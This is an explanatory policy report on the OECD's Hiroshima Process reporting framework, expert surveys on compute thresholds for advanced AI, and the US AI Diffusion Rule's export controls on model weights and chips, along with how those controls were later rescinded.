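In March 2024 G7 ministers agreed to monitor how organisations apply the code, and asked the OECD to design a method. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft that summer, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), which the British government published. The OECD opened the final version in February 2025, at the Paris AI summit.

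The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions, most of them open. They fell into seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. publishing information about advanced AI systems
4. internal governance and incidents
5. identifying AI-generated content
6. research on safety and social risks
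7. benefits for people and the world

In the first section, an organisation explained how it defines and classifies risks, including "unreasonable risks", how it tests systems before release and whether it uses outside experts. In the second, it described its security measures, including how it limits access to unreleased model weights. The OECD did not ask which models the organisation had or how much compute it had used to train them.

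### Who has reported

The OECD's public list contained 60 reports by 19 November 2026, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Some organisations reported in both years, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

Japanese organisations filed nine reports in 2025 and eight in 2026. American organisations filed seven each year. French organisations filed none in 2025 and ten in 2026, probably because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and promoted the new version of the framework. Most of the French participants, such as the Paris public transport operator RATP, are not known for training large models.

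Meta has not reported in either year, although its Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's compute threshold. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek cannot take part, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI.

That rule also excludes organisations from some countries that support the G7 process. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, counts 57 countries among the "friends" of the process. It finds that organisations from 13 of them, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, cannot report. It describes the position of three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) as unclear, because the EU as a whole has adhered to the Recommendation.

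### What the first reports contained

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, found that larger technology companies tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only some larger companies were trying out watermarks and similar technical markers.

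Several participants said the exercise had helped them internally, because technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. They also wanted clearer instructions, a simpler format and separate questions for different kinds of organisation.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on specific models, and only one focused on specific models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of other companies' systems.

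Most answers were too general to check. Organisations described red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Many did not make clear whether a practice was in place or only planned. The developers of the largest models had the most resources to give details, but some of their answers were vague or were mostly links to their own websites.

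The OECD's form was part of the problem, because a company that is asked whether it has a privacy policy can answer yes and add very little.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after testing it with organisations from seven countries. It wanted more small companies to take part, and announced that it was extending the framework "beyond large model developers" to the wider AI industry (OECD, 2026).

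| Feature | 2025 version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 39, mostly open | 31 numbered questions, many with tick boxes and follow-up questions |
| Role of the organisation | No separate tracks | Model developer, application developer or deployer, with recommended questions for each |
| Severe risks | How the organisation defines "unreasonable risks" | How it defines thresholds for severe risks |
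| AI agents | No specific question | Questions on risks, controls and emergency measures |
| Training compute | No question | No question |

The tick boxes let the OECD's analysts count answers. With the first questionnaire, they would have had to infer figures from essays of very different lengths. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, covers the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. Of these organisations, 26 build or use AI agents, and 20 of those have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

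The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* cites the Trade and Technology Council's 2024 list of terms for the meaning of "red teaming". As a result, a definition that American and European officials had agreed on reached companies in Japan, India and Canada, although the Council had stopped meeting at ministerial level.

When the new version was launched, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it (OECD, 2026), but only about 20 of them had filed a report by 19 November. Amazon, which had reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. The OECD will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

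### How the framework works without a threshold

The EU's AI Act needs a threshold because developers of models above it have duties they might prefer to avoid. The G7 framework imposes no duties, so the OECD can let each organisation decide whether its systems are "advanced".

According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD defines advanced AI systems in the reporting framework as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. This is almost the same as its general definition of an AI system. The G7's code was for "the most advanced" systems, but the reporting framework is open to nearly anyone who builds or uses AI.

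Some of the submissions are odd. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea has filed two reports. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, reported in 2025 but marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Reporting is voluntary, so Meta can ignore the framework, but it must comply with the AI Act.

In question 1A of version 2.0, the OECD asks how an organisation defines the point at which severe risks would be "unreasonable" without adequate safeguards. The organisation can describe capability thresholds, such as those companies promised in Seoul, or thresholds based on the severity, scale and reversibility of harm. If it has no formal thresholds, it can describe how it makes decisions instead.

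Full answers to question 1A help an official compare companies' policies. Suppose one developer tightens security when a model helps novices make a pathogen, and another waits until a model helps trained biologists. The official can see that the second developer allows more risk before it acts, but cannot tell which company's model is more dangerous, because the two may use different tests.

The reports are less useful for applying a compute threshold, because they do not show whether a company has trained a model above 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The OECD could ask for the training compute of each organisation's largest model, at least as a range, without attaching any consequences to the answer. But some developers keep the figure secret and might leave the question blank or stop reporting. The OECD instead consulted experts on compute thresholds in a separate survey.

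### One format for several governments

The main benefit of the reporting framework is that a company can describe its practices once, in a format the G7 governments support, and give the same document to customers and officials in many countries. This matters most to companies that work under several sets of rules.

The overlap with EU law is considerable but incomplete. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French organisation working on AI safety, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its authors report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partially with the rules. By that count, the two align on a little under half of all the questions:

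0.80 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46

A company can therefore reuse much of the evidence it prepares for the EU in its G7 report. It is less certain that a G7 report can be used for the EU, because the governments share a format but have not agreed to recognise the results. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so the European Commission does not have to accept a G7 report as proof of compliance.

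The biggest drawback is that nobody verifies the answers. Under the rules for the pilot of version 2.0, OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants if it discovers false information or conduct that contradicts the report. Somebody outside the OECD would usually have to find the problem first.

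Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what findings. They also suggest that governments consider good reports when buying AI systems. This would give companies a stronger reason to take part, but also to exaggerate if their reports didn't disclose what had been audited.

Participants strongly oppose ranking the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty. That objection is reasonable as long as nobody checks the answers, since a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it. It would be much weaker if independent auditors could examine the same evidence at both companies.

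## 2024 and 2025: the OECD asks experts whether compute thresholds make sense

The OECD took up compute thresholds in the summer of 2024, while it was still testing the G7 reporting framework. It opened a public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI systems on 26 July and surveyed experts on the same subject that autumn. When the consultation opened, the AI Act was six days from entering into force, the American order was still in effect, and ministers in Seoul had promised two months earlier to identify thresholds for severe risks.

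The OECD explained why it was asking about thresholds in its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. It cited the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations and a similar draft bill in California, and noted that some people considered such figures "somewhat arbitrary". It added that some governments seemed to regard compute as a temporary substitute until they could measure capabilities directly.

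In the consultation, the OECD asked six open questions, including how appropriate compute thresholds were, what other kinds of threshold might be useful, and what developers should have to do above a threshold. It did not ask how high a compute threshold should be or whether all countries should use the same one.

### How the survey worked

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both exercises. Three of its six authors worked for the OECD, and the others were at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford.

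The survey went to 379 experts: 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers at institutions such as MIT, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Of those invited, 166 (43.8%) took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024.

The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They could also skip a statement or answer "I don't know". An average near zero can mean that most people had no strong view, or that supporters and opponents cancelled each other out. The researchers therefore also calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the average.

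| Statement, in shortened form | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Some thresholds should depend on capabilities and safeguards | 1.13 |
| Some thresholds should depend on estimates of risk | 1.07 |
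| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should depend on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute thresholds | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts favoured capability and risk thresholds much more than compute thresholds. They also disagreed most about whether to have compute thresholds, with a standard deviation of 0.97. The next statement, on whether capability thresholds should determine when a company pauses development, was almost as divisive, at 0.958.

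The experts were lukewarm about having compute thresholds but more willing to use them to select systems for scrutiny. This second use limits compute to a first filter, which is also what Heim and Koessler recommend. Support was higher still, at 0.97, for requiring companies that exceed a compute threshold to carry out additional risk assessments. But fewer people rated this statement, and it was worded as if a threshold already existed.

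### What the experts meant by harmonised thresholds

International harmonisation had a high average score of 1.14, although five other desirable qualities scored higher, including external verification and enforceability. Under the full statement's loose definition of harmonisation, thresholds in different countries should, "as much as possible, be set in similar ways".

Two governments could meet that definition without choosing the same number. They might agree to count operations by the same method and set their thresholds just above the best existing models. If one government did this in 2024 and the other in 2026, their figures would differ. The statement also covered all kinds of thresholds, so an expert could support harmonising capability thresholds while opposing compute thresholds.

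The score of −0.53 for a single compute threshold is also easy to misread as opposition to international alignment. The statement belonged to a group about how many thresholds there should be, and the alternative was at least two tiers. An expert who wanted every country to require a notification at 10^25 operations and stricter safeguards at 10^26 would have rejected a single threshold while favouring complete international alignment.

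The experts also showed little enthusiasm for two or more tiers. "I don't know" answers were more common for the statements about several tiers (13.7%) and a single threshold (12.4%) than for any others in the survey.

The survey therefore shows strong support for common thresholds in general, but not for a particular number. None of its statements mentioned a figure, so the results give no reason to choose the EU's 10^25 over the US's 10^26, or vice versa. The experts also did not agree on how to derive a number. They gave only 0.31 to the idea of using scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and compute.

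There is also some tension between the experts' wish for thresholds that match across governments and their wish for "future-proof" ones. They gave 1.47 to the statement that thresholds should be future-proof, which the researchers defined as updating them periodically to reflect the state of the art. If each government updates its figure on its own schedule, thresholds that start out equal will diverge, so governments would have to coordinate every revision as well as the original number.

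### Who should set thresholds

The experts strongly opposed letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments alone set them (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people (1.08). Public authorities had set both existing compute thresholds, although companies and others could lobby or comment.

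The experts showed considerable support for letting intergovernmental organisations, which include the OECD, contribute (1.19), slightly more than for AI companies (1.12). But the researchers did not include an international body among the options for who should set the thresholds, so the result does not show whether the experts would want the OECD to set them.

Private-sector participants were more sceptical than the rest. Their average score for using compute thresholds to select systems for further scrutiny was −0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. The gap was almost as wide for separate thresholds for open-weight models (−0.42 and 0.52). Private-sector participants agreed that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, but less strongly than the others (0.50 and 1.33).

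A likely reason is that companies would have to pay for the extra scrutiny. But the private-sector group made up only 21.6% of participants who named their sector, and it was not limited to developers of large models. Participants who agreed to have their names published included employees of Microsoft, Google, IBM and the accounting firm PwC.

The paper also misprints the confidence interval for the difference on scrutiny as −0.148 to −0.43, which excludes the measured difference of −0.955. The lower end should probably be −1.48.

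### What people wrote in the consultation

The public consultation drew 45 participants. Anyone could comment after logging in, and one person used the pseudonym "Herp Derpingson". Others were well known in the field, including Lennart Heim, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Sara Hooker, who had written a paper on the limitations of compute thresholds.

Schuett and colleagues counted how many participants made each argument:

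| Argument | Participants |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should complement other kinds of threshold | 26 |
| Training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk | 25 |
| Compute indicates capabilities, so officials can select systems early | 19 |
| Compute thresholds can quickly become outdated | 14 |
| Compute is quantifiable | 12 |
| Compute thresholds are enforceable | 6 |
| Strong opposition to compute thresholds | 4 |
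| Compute thresholds are sufficient alone | 3 |

Only seven people took one of the two extreme positions. Many of the others thought compute was a poor measure of risk but would still use it alongside a better one. One participant warned that a threshold set too low would burden too many models, while one set too high would be "a decorative measure".

The most popular alternative was capability thresholds, which 19 participants mentioned. Fourteen suggested looking at where people use a system and how many users it has, much as the OECD had done in its classification framework. Thirteen discussed risk thresholds, and 11 discussed a system's autonomy.

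Only one participant called for coordinated global harmonisation. The consultation did not ask about harmonisation directly, so the low count does not contradict the survey. It suggests that experts readily endorse harmonisation when someone proposes it, but that it was not the main concern of those who wrote to the OECD.

### How far to trust the results

The experts were not a random sample, since most of those invited already advised the OECD. People in the United States and Britain made up 47% of the participants who gave a country. Some participants had also helped shape the debate. Heim, for example, had co-written one of the policy papers for the project and took part in both the survey and the consultation.

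Participation also fell as the survey went on. About 160 people rated each of the first statements, including the one on harmonisation, but 114 rated the statement on a single compute threshold. People who cared more about thresholds may have been more likely to continue. The paper also gives the total as 166 people, but it lists 116 who completed the survey and 55 who did not, which makes 171.

The wording probably influenced some answers. The researchers never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. The statement that compute alone should not settle whether a risk is unacceptable begins "Since training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk". Participants read this argument for agreeing before rating the statement, which makes the score of 1.20 weaker evidence of agreement.

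The experts answered in autumn 2024, before the US revoked its order and the EU's duties began. They had very little experience of how compute thresholds worked in practice.

The researchers call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative". That seems right for small differences between scores, but the gap between 1.14 for harmonisation and 0.28 for compute thresholds is large enough to take seriously despite these weaknesses.

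### Doubts among the OECD's own experts

The OECD's expert group on AI futures saw preliminary results on 14 November 2024, directly after a GPAI plenary. According to the OECD (2024), some members questioned the premise and wanted more thought about when thresholds are appropriate. They suggested that a threshold makes sense if risk rises substantially once a certain value is exceeded, and gave speed limits as an example.

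The comparison also applies to harmonisation. Countries have different speed limits but measure speed in much the same way, so a driver can easily tell which limits a car exceeds. Similarly, if governments agreed on how to count training compute, they could set different thresholds and developers could still easily tell which ones a model exceeds.

Several experts distinguished between how large a risk is, which researchers can investigate, and how much of it to tolerate, which depends on values.

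At the same meeting, the head of GPAI's expert support centre in Tokyo presented proposals for 2025. One was to identify technically achievable and politically feasible "red lines", meaning abilities or uses that are unacceptable regardless of safeguards. The group was more interested in developing scenarios of how AI might progress and affect different sectors. The OECD later published work of this kind in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026).

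### The Paris session of February 2025

On 7 February 2025 the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, held a two-hour session on thresholds at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. It was an official side event of the AI Action Summit. The agenda in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists speakers from the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind, Meta, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and several research organisations, but no US government official.

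The organisers wanted to learn from industries that already use numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour:

1 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10^−9

No manufacturer can test a new aircraft for billions of hours first, so engineers estimate the probability from what they know about the failure rates of individual parts and how those failures could combine.

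According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants saw two obstacles to doing this for AI. Advanced models are new and change constantly, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to list the ways they could cause harm.

Someone objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This answers the first obstacle well, because it suggests governments need not wait for decades of accident records. It answers the second less well, since a nuclear power plant has a fixed location and a much narrower range of uses than an AI model.

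The aviation figure is a risk threshold, and participants discussed how hard it is to translate such a threshold into one for a particular capability.

There was more agreement on which dangers to examine. Developers often set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for models that act autonomously. But participants warned against groupthink. They also warned against demanding the same standard of evidence in every area, since cybercrime is well established and risks from autonomous models are newer.

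The session ended without a proposed threshold. Afterwards, the organisers listed basic questions as open, including which accounting and evaluation methods to use for each type of threshold and what should happen when a model exceeds one.

### What the OECD has published since

By early December 2026, the OECD had apparently issued no recommendation on compute thresholds. Its new guidance for companies covers thresholds but lets each company decide how high to set them.

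Two OECD committees approved the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026. The OECD released it at the AI summit in India, according to the AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a page by Australia's contact point for the OECD's business guidelines. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for suppliers of data, chips and money as well as companies that develop or use AI. It describes how they should look for possible harms, prevent or reduce them, check the results and help remedy any harm that occurs.

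OECD (2026) suggests, as a practical example rather than a requirement, that a company's policies include "risk-tolerance thresholds" that separate low, medium and high risks and trigger closer investigation where necessary. The NIST framework also leaves companies to decide where to set these thresholds. Most survey participants had opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone, but they were considering thresholds for advanced systems, while the guidance covers AI in general.

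The guidance also has tables that match its steps to provisions in the AI Act, South Korea's AI law, the NIST framework and others. The tables help a company find related duties in different countries, but the OECD cautions that they do not establish equivalence.

On 4 December 2026 the OECD also published on its website *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé that does not represent its official position. The post argues that governments often cannot estimate the probability or severity of AI risks with confidence. It presents a guide that recommends making society more resilient, for instance by reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm can spread. Governments could do that without first agreeing on a threshold, but these measures would not identify which developers to supervise.

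### A common minimum instead of a common number

Researchers have not agreed on compute thresholds either. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some researchers support them if governments design them well, some would avoid them, and others would use them only in combination with more direct indicators of risk.

A more recent proposal, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), covers the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. It defines harmonisation as a common minimum plus a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still choose stricter thresholds. This definition is more demanding than the survey's "similar ways" but leaves companies more freedom than a single number for everyone.

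They found that companies' existing thresholds are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect. To translate between them, Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each type of attack:

expected harm = attacks per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack

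Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If a new model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm becomes $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. A regulator could set a common limit on this added harm and adjust the estimate depending on whether the developer releases the weights or only offers access through a controlled service.

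The paper's calculation is simple but relies on uncertain inputs. It uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for global damage from cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and its other inputs for cyberattacks are partly the researchers' own assumptions. For biological weapons, the researchers concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical minimum.

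## 2025 and 2026: compute thresholds in export controls

A few months after the OECD surveyed experts on compute thresholds, the United States put one into its export controls. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department added AI model weights to its list of controlled items, for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration never enforced the entry. In June 2026, the department restricted two AI models by naming them in a letter to their developer.

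### A list entry for model weights

The entry was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau wanted to keep the largest clusters of AI chips in low-risk countries and the weights of the most advanced models in secure facilities. The rule took effect immediately, but exporters had until 15 May to comply.

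Under entry 4E091, companies needed a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The bureau considered training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available. It also explained the 10^26 figure, which Biden's 2023 order had not done. It said controls on smaller models would be ineffective because companies already stored the weights of such models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation, above 10^26, to make it much easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

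The threshold was the same as in the 2023 order, when officials used it to decide which training runs to ask about. In 2025 they used it to set the level above which they thought they could still control who had the models.

Officials would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was based outside the United States and 18 partner countries. The bureau argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model, and that nobody could then stop the weights from spreading because they are so easy to copy.

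The control also applied to weights produced abroad on chips under US jurisdiction. If a French company had trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Paris, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company.

The bureau put no new restrictions on using the models over the internet, through an app or a programming interface. It also exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country. A foreign engineer at an American laboratory could therefore work with the weights, which US law might otherwise treat as a deemed export.

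### Counting to 10^26

The rule came with a method for counting training compute, which the 2023 order had lacked. For a simple network, the method gives the usual formula. Developers had to count the compute used for fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler would leave out, but not the compute used to collect and select data.

Developers also had to count some of the operations behind synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. If more than 10% of the operations involved training on unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate those data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

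Suppose a company trains model A with 7 × 10^25 operations and keeps the weights private. It spends 0.5 × 10^25 operations generating text with model A, then trains model B with 4 × 10^25 operations, half of them on that text. The count for model B is:

(4 + 0.5 + 7) × 10^25 = 1.15 × 10^26

Model B would need an export licence, but model A would not, even though the company used more compute to train A. The bureau presumably wanted to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting the work between two models. The method makes sense for that purpose, but an outside party can no longer check the count by looking at just one training run.

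### Open weights and a rising threshold

The bureau exempted published weights. It knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations at the time, and thought the benefits for small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for now. It also exempted models made by modestly retraining an open-weight one. The limit on this retraining is 2 × 10^25 additional operations in the bureau's explanation but 2.5 × 10^25 in the list entry. Both texts instead allow up to 25% of a reference amount of training, if that is higher.

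A further exemption covered closed models that were no more capable than the best open one, because nobody would bother to steal them. In effect, the threshold for a closed model was the higher of two numbers:

threshold = max(10^26, C)

Here C is the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model. If someone had released an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold for closed models would have risen to that number. The bureau specified that C should not fall as training methods improved. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could issue opinions on which models were exempt, using a combination of common benchmarks.

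Officials would use capability tests to adjust this compute threshold, whereas the EU's figure was fixed. The design had an obvious weakness, because a company unable to get a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could still legally publish them for everyone, including China's armed forces. The bureau said it would keep monitoring the risks of open models.

### Three groups of countries

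The rule treated chips and model weights differently depending on the country.

| Destination | AI chips | Weights of closed models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, Taiwan and ten EU members | No licence for companies based there, if they certify that they follow the rules | No licence for companies based there |
| Most other countries | Licences up to a national cap, and more for approved data centres | Normally refused, except for secure facilities of companies based in the US or a partner country |
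| China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Normally refused | Normally refused |

The national cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million points, counted with the same processing score as in the 2022 chip controls. Nvidia's H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 points, so the cap was worth about 50,000 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000

The cap of 50,000 H100s would have allowed about three clusters like the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Running at top speed, that many chips would complete 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The cap alone would therefore not have stopped a developer that controlled most of a capped country's chips from training a model above the threshold.

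A buyer could also receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The United States could double a country's cap if its government promised to protect the chips.

### Conditions on data centres abroad

Operators that wanted more chips could apply to become validated end users, a status the bureau had opened to data centres in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule created two versions of that status.

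A universal authorisation let a company based in the United States or a partner country build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. The company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

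A national authorisation covered one company in one country. Its limit rose from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau wanted these clusters to stay about a year behind those needed for the most advanced models.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the legal text, contains the detailed conditions. Among other things, an operator had to:

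- meet a strict US government security standard and have an independent assessor certify this every year
- store controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how quickly data could leave them
- vet staff, and have guards on patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time
- report its chips twice a year and let the bureau inspect its records on site
- get permission before training a model above the threshold outside the partner countries, or for a customer based outside them

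Applicants for a national authorisation also had to explain how they would verify that the chips were still in the country. The bureau suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel to a nearby secure server and back. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives within four milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 800 kilometres, so the chips are no more than 400 kilometres from the server. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network may have caused the delay.

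In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill, the Chip Security Act, to require location checks for exported AI chips more generally.

The Council's export control group had never agreed on joint inspections. Under the Diffusion Rule, American officials would themselves have set the conditions for data centres in Warsaw or Lisbon.

### Ten EU members inside, seventeen outside

The ten EU members among the partners were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the other 17 members, which included Austria, Poland, Portugal, Greece and all three Baltic states.

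The partners' chip exemption depended on both a data centre's location and its ownership. Neither a Polish company's data centre in Berlin nor a German company's in Warsaw would have qualified.

The Commission objected the same day. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said the Commission was concerned about the restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". It argued that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's own economic and security interest. The two commissioners had already complained to the Biden administration and hoped to settle the matter with the next one.

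Members of the European Parliament added that the rule threatened the single market by sorting member states into tiers. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* warned that companies from the partner countries might build fewer data centres in Poland and that the country might have to import the most advanced models.

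The single-market argument is strong, because goods move freely between Berlin and Warsaw but American law would have treated a shipment of chips between them as a re-export. The bureau had chosen partners whose governments take measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in the common interest. Those criteria do not explain why Sweden qualified and Slovenia did not, since both apply the same EU dual-use regulation. At the Council's Leuven meeting nine months earlier, the United States had pointed to its wider licence exceptions for EU members.

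The shortage of chips was a less immediate problem, because few of the 17 countries were likely to need 50,000 H100s in 2025, and their companies could have bought smaller numbers without a licence.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the bureau told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime and promised a replacement "in the future". Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) noted that the measures announced that day did not cover closed model weights.

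The rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule. GAO concluded that it did in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May. The department should therefore have submitted the announcement to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government had five years to pursue violations.

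In January 2026 the bureau began case-by-case review of applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this applied only to chips that had first entered the United States and incurred a 25% tariff. The department also drafted a new worldwide licence requirement for AI chips but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

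The Commerce Department formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) describes the repeal together with new licence requirements for five countries. The repeal probably also removed the export-control entry for model weights, because the rule had created that entry.

### From a list of models to the users of chips

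Since May 2025 the United States has relied mainly on controls that depend on who uses the chips and for what. When the bureau announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued three guidance documents, on chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and the risks of using advanced Chinese chips (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025).

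The document on training is the most relevant to models. According to TechRound, a British business news site, exporters needed a licence to sell chips to foreign cloud companies if customers might use them to train hostile models. Cloud companies risked penalties for renting chips to Chinese military projects, and moving chips that were already abroad could require approval if they might help an adversary's weapons work. This is a typical end-use control. It depends on a model's purpose, whatever its size, so it could cover even a small model for guiding missiles.

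A cloud company may struggle to apply it, because the company can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but usually can't tell whether an army will use the finished model.

A control based on the customer's headquarters is easier to apply. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in embargoed countries and to their subsidiaries elsewhere. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance stating that this requirement still applied. The think tank FDD (2026) saw the guidance as evidence of an earlier failure to control sales to Chinese companies abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded that the enforcement pause had always been narrower than some companies assumed.

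The drafting of the Diffusion Rule probably contributed to the confusion. The rule had narrowed the older provision on companies from embargoed countries to less powerful chips, because the new worldwide licence requirement covered the most powerful ones. Once the bureau stopped enforcing that requirement, a reader could conclude that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence for the less powerful chips but not for the most powerful ones.

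In November 2026 the bureau extended the controls to remote access. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials no longer have to connect the customer to a military project.

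The same rule restored the licence requirements that had applied to certain groups of countries before the Diffusion Rule. It also extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempted American companies operating there. The division of EU members into partners and others has lapsed.

| US measure | Trigger | State in early December 2026 |
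|---|---|---|
| Licence for model weights | 10^26 or more training operations | Never enforced; repealed |
| National caps on chips | Combined processing performance | Never enforced; repealed |
| Universal and national data-centre authorisations | The operator's ownership and security | Repealed; the simpler programme of October 2024 should remain |
| Location checks for national authorisations | A chip's movement to another country | Repealed with those authorisations |
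| Licence for sales to Chinese companies anywhere | The buyer's headquarters | In force |
| Licence for data centres with Chinese customers | The customers' headquarters and the computing power they receive | In force |
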